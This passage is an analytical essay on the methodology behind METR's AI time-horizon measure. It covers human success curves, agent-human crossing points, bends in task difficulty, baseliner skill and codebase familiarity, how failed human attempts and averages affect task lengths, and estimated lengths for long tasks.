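The doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's robustness check, but every variation kept two of METR's choices. METR defines an agent's horizon by a fixed 50% success rate, however often people succeed on tasks of the same length, and it treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. A third view is that these two choices strongly affect the measured growth rate, so a check that keeps both doesn't address the main question.

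### How often people succeed

Nearly half of the baseliners' attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed, so one can fit a success curve to them, as METR does for agents. Kwa and colleagues did this and found a human 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. One would expect about eight hours, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. By this measure, o3's horizon of 110 minutes already exceeded that of the baseliners.

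Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because their payment scheme encouraged contractors to abandon a task that was going badly and start another.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes building people's success rates into the measure, because the 50% threshold has no known connection to what people achieve. An agent that matched METR's baseliners exactly at every task length would have a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes, the post's more precise figure for people. It would seem years away from a one-month horizon. Nobody knows how often people would succeed on month-long tasks that continued METR's trend in difficulty. Such tasks might be more like proving a hard theorem than doing a long series of routine jobs. Extending the fitted human curve to one month gives a success rate of about 3%, or about 7% if a month means METR's 167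 working hours.

METR also drew on a comparison with people when it chose one month as a forecasting target. Kwa and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's definition of a "1-month AGI", an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the same task. Whether a 50% success rate on month-long tasks meets that standard depends on how often people succeed at those tasks.

### Where the human and agent curves cross

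The post therefore replaces the fixed threshold with the human success curve. Its measure is the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one, so that the agent is more reliable on shorter tasks and people are more reliable on longer ones. Setting the two curves equal gives

log₂ t* = log₂ h + m × (log₂ h − log₂ hₚ), with m = βₚ/(β − βₚ)

- t* is the crossing point.
- h and β are the agent's 50% horizon and the steepness of its curve.
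- hₚ and βₚ are the same two quantities for people.

The expression in brackets is the agent's lead over people, in doublings. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes and people's is 98, so its lead is about half a doubling. The steepness is 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.38 for people, so m is 1.9. The crossing point is a little under one doubling above 137 minutes, at about 260 minutes. Unrounded values give the post's figure of 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours.

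The denominator of m is the difference in steepness between the two curves. As the agent's curve becomes nearly as shallow as the human one, m grows without limit, and even a tiny lead puts the crossing point at an extremely long task length. Both curves are straight lines on a plot of the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length. If the lines are parallel, they never meet, and an agent with any lead is ahead at every length.

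Claude Opus 4.5 comes close to this case. Its steepness is 0.40, and the post puts its crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released shortly before it, is 440 minutes. The author warns against taking the larger number literally, and the formula shows why. With Opus 4.5's horizon held at 289 minutes, changing only the steepness of its curve gives these crossing points:

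| Steepness of the agent's curve | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | 38 hours |
| 0.48 | 12 days |
| 0.43 | 2 years |
| 0.40 | 460,000 years |
| 0.38 | None; the agent is ahead at every length |

The difference between 460,000 years and the post's figure comes entirely from rounding the slopes to two decimal places.

A shallow curve can also reflect weakness on easy tasks, because METR's curve has only two parameters and failing more of those tasks can flatten it. According to the post, Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable than the latest GPT-5 models on the shortest tasks.

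The shallow human curve does not show that people who get through the first part of a task rarely fail later, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Zhao (2026) demonstrates this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* by simulating tasks that each had a constant risk of failure per minute, which varied between tasks. The curve fitted to all of them still looked as if the risk fell over the course of a task.

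### Why the crossing point grows faster

The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, whereas the standard horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Much of this difference follows from the construction. In the formula, log₂ h appears once by itself and once multiplied by m, so each doubling of the standard horizon produces

1 + m = β/(β − βₚ)

doublings of the crossing point, as long as the agents' steepness stays the same. With GPT-5's steepness of 0.58, that is 2.9 doublings. Dividing 6.8 months by 2.9 gives 2.3 months, fairly close to the measured 1.9, without any additional progress by the agents. Older models had somewhat different slopes, so this is only a rough calculation.

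The standard measure corresponds to a βₚ of zero, with a flat line at 50% in place of the human curve. The time horizon and its doubling time therefore both depend on how fast the reference curve falls with task length. This is true even if every human time is exactly right, because the calculation also uses how often people succeed.

The author also argues that the crossing point is growing faster than exponentially. A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date, would be consistent with agents' slopes catching up with people's. On a standard comparison that penalises extra parameters, the hyperbola received 99% of the weight and the exponential 1%. For the ordinary 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead, with 55%. These results exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author cautions that they depend heavily on the choice of models.

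The evidence that the slopes are catching up steadily is weak. The author found a significant but noisy trend among OpenAI's models, and extending it in a straight line puts parity with people at about 2029 instead of 2026. A commenter objected that the ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, which depends only on the slope, had shown no consistent direction from one OpenAI model to the next.

### If people were more reliable than METR's baseliners

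Since METR distrusts its human failure rates, the post tests what would happen if people did better on long tasks. METR's human curve implies that people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. The author raised that figure to 50% and then to 80% by making the curve shallower, without changing the success rate on one-minute tasks. The hyperbolic fit then gave a new date when agents would overtake people at every task length.

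| Assumed human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Projected date |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's human curve) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

Raising the human success rate to 50% delays the projected date by less than four months. By the time of a later comment, Opus 4.5 had practically caught up with METR's baseliners, and the author described the delay as a move from early to late 2026.

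The crossing points are far less stable. If people succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's crossing point drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. This is slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes, so the order of the two models reverses. If people had the eight-hour horizon that METR's payments suggest, the formula would put Opus 4.5's crossing point at about 80 minutes.

The growth rate is also sensitive to the human success rate. If humans succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, βₚ is about 0.26. Each doubling of the standard horizon then produces 1.8 doublings of the crossing point instead of 2.9, so a standard doubling time of 6.8 months corresponds to a crossing-point doubling time of about 3.8 months instead of 2.3.

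The projected dates are also less reliable than their stability suggests. A hyperbolic fit assumes that parity will arrive on some finite date, and this one estimates that date from only a handful of models. Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, practically matched the human curve well before the projected date of September 2026.

The calculations support the author's conclusion that METR needs better human baselines. They also show that a 50% horizon does not measure how close agents are to human performance. But the proposed replacement depends most on how often people succeed at long tasks, the part of the human data METR trusts least. Until someone measures those success rates with suitable incentives, 1.9 months is not a reliable estimate of how fast agents are gaining on people.

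### Letting difficulty bend with human time

METR's other choice is to treat equal multiples of human time as equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 AI models. In their simpler fit, the log-odds that agent j succeeds on a task of length t are

αⱼ − β × f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the agent's ability and β is a steepness that all agents share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can flatten or steepen but never fall. All 26 agents share f, so their combined results determine its shape.

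Thomas Kwa had already recommended a monotone spline in the January note for METR (2026), although the suite had too few tasks to support many more parameters. METR later fitted a separate spline to each agent, but these splines predicted no better than its simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian think sharing one spline across agents probably explains the different result.

Their second fit is an item-response model, which also estimates how hard each individual task is:

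difficulty of a task = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect allows all the tasks in a family, such as the crosswords, to be harder than expected for their length, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Agents' results therefore help determine each task's difficulty. To find an agent's horizon, Nguyen and Fithian average its predicted success over the spread of difficulties at each task length and take the length at which the average is 50%.

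The item-response model also gives less weight to repeated attempts. If an agent's attempts at a task were independent, METR's type of curve would predict that they would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, so a sixth attempt usually adds little information beyond the first five.

### The flat region from 2 to 30 minutes

Task difficulty for AI agents rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A typical half-hour task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes people a few minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

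A straight line can fit well overall despite such a bend. *BRIDGE* (2026), which describes a method for predicting human completion times from AI results, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from agents' performance and fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line accounted for 81% of the variation. But the tasks span about 17 doublings of human time, and the flat region covers fewer than four of them, so the line can be wrong there and still fit well overall.

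Nguyen and Fithian also tested their fits on task families they had left out of the estimation. Both fits did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Much of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual agents, the improvement was within the margin of error, so the evidence depends on combining all 26 agents.

The horizons of those mid-range agents changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the straight-line and spline fits nearly match. Where an agent's curve is flat, its success rate is almost the same on 4-minute and 15-minute tasks, so a slight change in its results can move its horizon, the point where the curve crosses 50%, by several minutes in either direction.

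It is unclear why the curve is flat there. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are accurate and do not test them. A fixed overhead for reading instructions would make the curve steeper, because it compresses the recorded times of short tasks. But an overhead that varies from task to task could flatten the curve, because recorded times would then track difficulty less closely. In that case, more careful timing would remove some of the flattening. If the curve is flat because different things are hard for people and agents in tasks of this length, better baselines would not change it.

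### What a constant doubling time means if difficulty bends

Suppose that each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except in the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2 units. If the best agents gain one unit of ability every 200 days, their horizon would double every 40 days inside the flat region and every 200 days outside it. Their horizon growth would suddenly accelerate and later slow down, even though the agents improved at a steady pace.

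METR's plot has no such jump, and a comparison by Nguyen and Fithian helps explain why. They rescaled the abilities from their item-response model to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, without first converting them into human time through the bent curve. The rescaled abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons, a visibly closer match than the model's own horizons gave. METR's trend thus seems to track ability more closely than it tracks the length of task that agents complete half the time.

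Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. In their analysis, a constant doubling time still means that ability has risen at a steady rate. But the figure of "one doubling every 131 days" depends on converting ability into human time at an average rate for the whole suite, and that rate is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

This matters most for trends that begin in 2023 or 2024, when the leading models were in the flat region. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and that of the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in late 2024, was 29 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes is 6.2 doublings above GPT-4's. If GPT-4's true horizon were 15 minutes, which would require only slightly more ability, the difference would be 4.3 doublings, and the doubling time between those two models would be about 45% longer. A line fitted through many models would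 change less, and the trend since 2019 would change even less.

Growth is less affected between agents whose time horizons are well beyond 30 minutes, because difficulty there rises nearly in line with the logarithm of human time. But the suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the same pattern. A fit that assumes a straight line could not reveal a change. If difficulty leveled off again as tasks got longer, steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration, and if difficulty rose more steeply, it would look like a slowdown.

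## Who is timed: skill and familiarity with the code

How long a task takes depends partly on who does it. An engineer may be faster because they are more skilled or because they already know the code. Kwa and colleagues use the term "context" for information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, the maintainer of a software package may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, and may know which file to open and whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

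METR's baseliners are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times. They also have much less context than an employee, which lengthens the times. METR reduced this second effect by designing tasks that need little context, but baseliners still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. Ordinary work often needs much more context. Kwa and colleagues ran a small study of such work on one of METR's internal code repositories.

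### Six pieces of real work

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from the repository that holds the time-horizon analysis. They split one issue that described two unrelated pieces of work, which made six tasks. METR's staff had resolved these issues as part of their jobs, and the models could not have seen them in training. Kwa and colleagues recorded how long these maintainers took, had outside contractors attempt some of the same tasks, and ran three models from 2024 on all six.

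Maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would a colleague's pull request, which is a proposed change to the code:

- 1 if they could merge it as it was
- 0.75 if it had small blemishes but they could still merge it
- 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging
- 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite

Kwa and colleagues also tried contractors as graders, but the contractors were less consistent. Their scores correlated at 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers.

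| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | none | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

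The model scores are averages over at least five attempts. Contractors took about 6 to 19 times as long as maintainers; Kwa and colleagues give the range as 5 to 18 times.

Issue 8 has a one-sentence description, which notes that the hierarchical bootstrap does not reweight runs. A maintainer knows what that means and where the code is. Contractors often lacked this background and had to spend time working it out. The paper gives the question "what is bootstrapping again?" as an example.

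Issue 11 was the simplest task for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten Python files, while a contractor needed an hour and a half. The three models made 31 attempts in total, and none produced a version the maintainers would have merged. GPT-4o's average of 0.02 corresponds to a score of 0.25 on one of its 12 attempts and zero on the rest.

### Agents did about as well as contractor times predict

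Kwa and colleagues compared these results with the models' success rates on METR's tasks of similar length, and found that maintainer time was a poor predictor. A rough calculation shows how poor. It uses the three models' horizons on METR's suite (9, 29 and 39 minutes) and a steepness of 0.6 for each, which makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. These are the averages for the four issues that have both human times:

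| Model | Success predicted from maintainer times | Success predicted from contractor times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The scores include partial credit, so they are not exactly success rates. Still, predictions based on contractor times are within ten percentage points of the score for every model, while those based on maintainer times are 37 to 46 points too high. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of someone with little context than to that of someone who knows the code.

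Contractor times are much less informative about which issues the agents could solve. All four issues took contractors between 69 and 113 minutes, yet o1 scored at least 0.85 on two of them and zero on the other two.

The overall match may be partly luck, because agents and contractors struggled for different reasons. Contractors did not know some of the tools, such as DVC, a program for managing data and analysis steps. Agents did not have that problem, but they had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase. There is no reason to expect these handicaps to stay the same size. If agents have become better at navigating unfamiliar repositories since 2024, they will have improved faster on issues like these than on METR's low-context suite.

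### Does familiarity matter less on longer tasks?

If contractors took 16 times as long as maintainers on every task, switching to maintainer times would divide every horizon by 16 but not change the doubling time. The level of the horizons would still matter for predicting when agents can replace an experienced employee. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so agents would reach any given horizon about 17 months later with a doubling time of 131 days, or 27 months later with one of 207 days.

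The table suggests, however, that the ratio falls with length, from 14 to 19 on the five-minute issues to 5.7 on the 20-minute one. One way to describe these numbers is

contractor's time ≈ 70 minutes + 2.2 × maintainer's time

The 70 minutes would be the time spent getting to know the repository, and the factor of 2.2 would reflect a slower pace after that. For issue 9-1, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, a contractor would need nearly ten hours on this formula, only 2.5 times as long.

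With a falling ratio, horizons measured in maintainer time would be shorter but would appear to grow faster. Suppose agents' horizons on this kind of work rise from 81 minutes to nearly ten hours in contractor time, or 2.9 doublings. In maintainer time, they rise from 5 minutes to 235, or 5.6 doublings. A doubling time of 131 days in contractor time would then be about 67 days in maintainer time. SWE-bench Verified, where the annotators assumed some familiarity with the code, shows the same pattern.

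The ratio would plausibly fall somewhat in any case, because people have to learn a codebase only once and have time to do so during a long project. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their forecasting target partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce something of value around then.

But the evidence for a falling ratio in this study is one contractor's attempt at one issue, which scored 0.25. METR normally counts only successful baselines, so it would have discarded this attempt. The other three pairs are all five-minute issues, so they cannot show whether the ratio changes with task length. The contractor on issue 8 would also have needed more time to produce something the maintainers could merge. Another hour would raise the ratio from 5.7 to 8.7, and another three and a half hours to 16. Three and a half hours seems unlikely, since the maintainers considered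 the missing changes minor.

Chance could also explain the difference. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the typical spread between people on the same task is a factor of 2.3. With that much variation, a gap this large between the five-minute and 20-minute issues would appear in more than a quarter of such studies even if the true ratio were constant. The maintainers' times are also rough, since all are multiples of five minutes. If the five-minute issues actually took the maintainers three minutes, their average ratio would be 27, and if they took seven, it would be 11.

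A contractor's time on issue 9-1 would be much more informative. A constant ratio of 16 implies about 63 hours of work, while a fixed amount of time for learning the repository implies about 10 hours. These predictions are so far apart that even one successful attempt would favour one of them fairly clearly.

### Faster engineers

If the top engineers Thomas Kwa mentions in the January note for METR were faster than METR's baseliners by the same factor on every task, timing them instead would lower the measured time horizons but not change their growth rate.

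Skill seems unlikely to speed up tasks of every length by the same factor. Someone choosing the file most likely to contain a password spends most of the time reading four file names, and being an excellent engineer hardly helps. On a day-long debugging task, an expert can save hours by not pursuing the wrong idea. Timing only top engineers would therefore probably reduce the measured times for long tasks more than for short ones and flatten the trend, whereas timing maintainers might steepen it. If top engineers were no faster on tasks of a few seconds but three times as fast on tasks of an hour or more, o3's horizon would fall from 110 minutes to 37. The doubling time since 2019, calculated from GPT-2 and o3 alone, would lengthen by about 16%.

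METR's original suite already mixes two groups, using its own staff's completion times for the SWAA tasks and contractors' times for the longer ones. If contractors would have taken 1.5 times as long on SWAA, the staff times make the shortest tasks look too short and growth look too fast. Using contractors' times throughout would then raise GPT-2's horizon from 2 seconds to 3 and lengthen the doubling time between the same two models by about 5%.

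Kwa and colleagues checked their results using the best time on each task, the worst time, and only the baseliners in whose abilities they were "subjectively very confident". They found the results largely robust to all three checks but gave no figures for them.

METR's checks with the best and worst times should not change the doubling time. If people typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of two baseliners' times is about 1.6 times the faster time, and the slower time is about 1.6 times the mean. Task lengths based on the worst times would then be about 2.6 times those based on the best times. This ratio would be much the same for short and long tasks unless the spread between people, or the number of baselines per task, changed with length. With four baseliners, for example, the geometric mean is about 2.4 times the fastest time. If a suite had four baselines on each short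 task and two on each long one, METR's switch to best times would therefore reduce the short tasks' lengths more, widening the gap between the shortest and longest tasks by about half a doubling.

### Stronger people on harder tasks

Differences in baseliners' skill can bias estimates of task length even if METR has several baselines for every task. Suppose average engineers do the one-minute tasks, and engineers who work twice as fast do the eight-hour ones. A task that would take an average engineer 16 hours is then recorded as an eight-hour task. Using the slowest time doesn't correct this, because everyone who attempted the task was fast. Restricting the data to trusted baseliners helps only if those on long tasks are no more skilled than those on short ones.

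In this example, long tasks look too short, so the measured growth rate is too low. The recorded lengths run from one minute to eight hours, or 8.9 doublings, but the same tasks would span 9.9 doublings if average engineers were timed. If the baseliners' skill rises steadily over that range, a measured doubling time of 131 days should be corrected to about 118 days.

This could happen unintentionally. METR wanted successful baselines, so it had a reason to assign specialised tasks to specialists, and its payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up on tasks that did not suit them. The people who finished the hardest tasks may therefore be unusually good at them.

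RE-Bench has a related problem because its baseliners could use AI tools, whereas METR excluded HCAST attempts that used disallowed ones. Kwa and colleagues say this may have made the human scores on RE-Bench too high. Higher human scores raise the pass mark on RE-Bench instead of shortening the tasks, but they also lower recent agents' horizons, because agents fail some long tasks that they would have passed if people had worked without AI.

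Poor matching of baseliners to tasks has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues attribute some of the human failures to insufficient expertise, and other baseliners who lacked expertise may have succeeded but taken longer. If this happened more often on long, specialised tasks, METR has overestimated the length of those tasks and therefore the growth rate. The net direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

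Such a test requires an anonymous identifier for the person behind each attempt, including the attempts on short tasks. An analyst could then fit

log(time) = task effect + person effect + noise

and see whether the people who did the long tasks were generally faster. This works only if the same people also did some shorter tasks that other baseliners attempted. If strong engineers did only long tasks and weaker ones only short tasks, the analyst could not distinguish a hard task done by a fast person from an easier task done by a slow one.

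METR could create the overlap deliberately by having ten baseliners attempt the same four tasks, with typical times of 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and eight hours. That would take about 130 hours, or 5% of the baseline time in the original paper. It would put the ten people on a common scale and show whether the faster ones have a larger advantage on long tasks. To measure the effect of familiarity, METR would also need maintainers and contractors to attempt the same issues at several lengths, with enough time for the contractors to finish.

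## Which attempts count and how they are averaged

Even the suitable people METR finds for a task fail some of their attempts. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so the failed ones don't count toward the average.

Under this rule, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts on HCAST, or 62%. Some of the other attempts were discarded for other reasons, such as the use of disallowed AI tools, so the real failure rate may be a little under 38%. On SWAA, only about 5% of attempts failed.

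Failures are also handled differently in the two task sets. METR wrote 71 SWAA tasks and dropped five that more than one person had failed, but an HCAST task that nobody solved could stay in the suite with a length that researchers estimated. On SWAA's fill-in-the-blank tasks, people could keep trying until they got the answer right, so the task length includes time spent on wrong answers.

### METR's reasons for ignoring failures

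One practical reason is that to make full use of the failures, METR would need to know how the chance of success on each task rises with the time people spend on it, which takes many attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number in TH1.1 at about four. Even ignoring how success depends on time, if two out of four people succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

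The other reason is that many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI agents. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored. The pay scheme also contributed, since a stuck contractor could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly and moving on.

### One task with two successes and two failures

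Suppose four people attempt a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in three, and the other two stop after six hours without a solution. Under METR's rule, the task's length is about 2.4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times.

Survival analysis would use all four attempts. This statistical method handles durations known only to exceed some value, such as the survival times of patients still alive when a medical study ends. In the January note for METR, Thomas Kwa explained that it would treat a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours, and that this would increase the measured task lengths.

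If completion times for the invented task are log-normal and the typical spread between people is a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the survival estimate of the median time is 5.2 hours, more than twice METR's figure. This is the median that best fits two finishes, at two and three hours, and two unknown times above six hours. METR's figure is comparable because it is a geometric mean, which also estimates the median when times are log-normal.

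| Method | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes | 2.4 hours |
| Survival estimate | 5.2 hours |
| Total hours worked per success | 8.5 hours |

The last row divides the 17 hours that all four people worked by their two solutions. An employer who had to pay for every attempt might care most about this number, but it measures the total hours worked per solution, not how long one person needs to solve the task.

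The survival estimate depends heavily on when unsuccessful people quit. If the two who failed had quit after one hour instead of six, the estimate would be only 2.9 hours. Knowing that someone needs more than an hour adds little when the others took two or three hours.

Which estimate is best also depends on why people stopped. If they were bored, the survival estimate is better, even though METR gives boredom as a reason for ignoring failures. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of losing interest in each hour of work. Then 81% of the people who need two hours will finish, but only 43% of those who need eight, so the successful attempts include too many fast people. Survival analysis corrects for this, as long as slow people are no more likely than fast ones to quit in any given hour.

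If the two people lacked the necessary expertise, METR's rule gives the more accurate estimate, because METR wants to know how long a task takes someone with the relevant skills. Survival analysis would treat people who could never have solved the task as experts who needed more time, and would therefore overestimate its length.

Pay creates the opposite problem. Survival analysis assumes that someone who quits after an hour would have needed about as long as the people still working at that point. Contractors who quit because a task was going badly would probably have needed longer, so even the survival estimate would be too short.

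Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring people's failures is least justified where agents would fail for the same reasons, for example on tasks that require guessing. Suppose people spend an hour on a task and then must guess, and only one in four guesses correctly. Under METR's rule, this counts as a one-hour task, although an agent as capable as the baseliners would fail it three times out of four.

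### Why the bias grows with task length

METR's rule affects the growth rate only if it shortens the estimated times of some tasks by a larger factor than others. It may do so because people fail more often on longer tasks, partly because most baseliners had to stop after eight hours.

If a typical engineer would finish a task in eight hours, again with a spread of 2.3, half the baseliners would finish within the limit, and the geometric mean of those finishers' times would be 4.1 hours. On a task that typically takes one hour, the limit would stop fewer than one person in a hundred, and the recorded length would be 59 minutes.

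But the time limit can't explain most of the failures on shorter tasks. The success curve fitted to METR's baseliners has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and implies that only 57% of people succeed on one-hour tasks.

Assuming that everyone who failed would have needed longer than everyone who succeeded gives a rough upper limit on the bias from counting only successful attempts. If 60% of people succeed, their median time is then the 30th percentile of the times everyone would have needed. The more those times vary between people, the further this is below the median for everyone.

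| Recorded length | Human success rate | Length if all failures were slower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 95% (SWAA average) | 10.6 seconds | 1.1 |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 20 minutes | 1.3 |
| 1 hour | 57% | 1.6 hours | 1.6 |
| 4 hours | 38% | 8.3 hours | 2.1 |
| 8 hours | 30% | 19 hours | 2.4 |

The success rates below the first row come from the fitted human curve. The true ratios are probably smaller, since some of the people who gave up would have finished quickly if they had continued, and others lacked the skills METR was looking for.

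Under this assumption, going from one hour to four hours takes about 2.4 doublings instead of two. A doubling time of 131 days measured over that range would really be about 111 days. The trend since 2019 would change less. GPT-2's horizon would hardly move, o3's would rise from 110 to about 197 minutes, and the doubling time between them would fall by 6%.

Kwa and colleagues also say they may be underestimating the pace of improvement for this reason, although noise in the recorded lengths has the opposite effect at the top of the range.

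Ignoring failed attempts can shorten only the task lengths that come from baselines. It does not directly affect RE-Bench, which METR fixed at eight hours, or tasks whose lengths researchers estimated, and these make up most of the suite's longest tasks. Suppose a task recorded as four hours really takes people eight, while another task's estimated length of eight hours is correct. An agent that progressed from the first to the second would appear to have doubled its horizon, although both tasks take people equally long. Ignoring failures can therefore make growth look too fast where estimated lengths replace measured ones, even though it can make growth look too slow among the measured tasks. The estimates may share some of the bias, however, because researchers based them partly on similar tasks with successful baselines.

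### Geometric and arithmetic means

METR takes the geometric mean of the times it keeps, which limits the influence of slow attempts. The arithmetic mean would be more useful for budgeting, because the total cost of hiring many people depends on it.

The increase of about 25% that Kwa expected from switching to the arithmetic mean would be a constant factor only if short and long tasks had about the same number of successful baselines. For log-normal times, the expected ratio between the two means is

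arithmetic mean / geometric mean = exp(s² × (1 − 1/n) / 2)

where n is the number of successful baselines and s is the natural logarithm of the spread between people. With a spread of 2.3, the arithmetic mean is larger by the following amounts:

| Successful baselines | Expected increase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 30% |
| Very many | 41% |

Kwa's 25% is close to the value for three successes. Long tasks often have fewer successes because more people fail them. A task with one success has the same length under either mean, so switching to the arithmetic mean could lengthen a short task with four successes by 30% and leave a long task with one success unchanged.

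That would narrow the gap between short and long tasks by about 0.4 doublings and make growth look slower. Spread over the nearly twelve doublings since 2019, it would lengthen the doubling time by only about 3%. If people's times vary more on long tasks than on short ones, the effect would be smaller or even reverse.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, examined several of these problems together. It treated the human times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to its estimates of the horizons and the doubling time.

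*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an earlier reanalysis of the TH1.1 results, found a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. According to the paper, this interval was too narrow because the calculation treated human times as known.

ErnestScribbler's main results were:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons | Effect on doubling time |
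|---|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider | Under 10% |
| Take failed attempts into account | 28% to 47% higher | Under 10% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times higher or lower | Under 10% |

These variations test the doubling time more severely if they allow the average error to change with task length.

Including the uncertainty in human times has only a limited effect. Long tasks have fewer successful human attempts, and some have none, so their lengths are less certain. But if those lengths are as likely to be too long as too short, most of the errors average out across tasks.

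Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the intervals widened by 14% on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty from human times is a little over half as large as the uncertainty METR already included. GPT-5's interval of 68 to 281 minutes would widen to roughly 62 to 310.

The systematic error could arise if METR's baseliners were all slower, or all faster, than the engineers METR meant to represent. If they were slower by a factor of 2.3, o3's correct horizon would be 48 minutes instead of 110, and if they were faster by the same factor, it would be 253 minutes. Timing more people from the same pool would not reveal the error. The error would multiply every horizon by the same factor, so varying its size does not test the growth rate.

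Accounting for failures is the most informative variation, because failures become more common as tasks get longer. ErnestScribbler's increase of 28% to 47% also seems plausible. HCAST's overall success rate is 62%, so if we assume that everyone who failed was slower than everyone who succeeded, the typical task becomes 51% longer, just above that range.

An increase of this size has little effect on the long-run trend, even if it is larger for some models than for others. If GPT-2's horizon stayed the same and the latest model's rose by 47%, the doubling time since 2019 would shorten by about 5%. Over a single year, raising the first model's horizon by 28% and the last model's by 47% would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to 122 days.

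Stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that could matter more. If the recorded lengths of only the long tasks were too short by a factor of 2.3, the true doubling time since 2019 would be about 188 days instead of 207, a change of just under 10%. The effect could be larger over a single year. If the leading models moved from correctly timed tasks to the affected ones during that year, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of 92 days.

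## Long tasks with few or no measured human times

The recorded lengths of METR's longest tasks are mostly estimates. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts supplied the lengths of 29% of the tasks in the whole suite, or about 66 tasks. If these include the 26 long tasks without measured times, about a fifth of the tasks under eight hours lack a usable measurement, compared with 84% of the longer ones.

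A task can lack a measured human time because nobody attempted it or because nobody who attempted it succeeded. A researcher then estimates how long it would take a human, sometimes after consulting an expert. According to METR's results page, researchers can also use the time someone took while testing that the task worked.

These estimates hardly mattered while agents' horizons were under an hour, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours falls within the range of the estimated task lengths. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours and reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. These results could mean a horizon of 8 hours or 16, depending on how long the tasks would really take people.

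Adding long tasks made the published horizons look more certain. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But the bootstrap doesn't account for errors in task lengths, so an extra task narrows the interval as much when its length is estimated as when it is measured.

### How large the errors are

In its March 2026 note, METR measured the noise in both kinds of task length. The underlying model is

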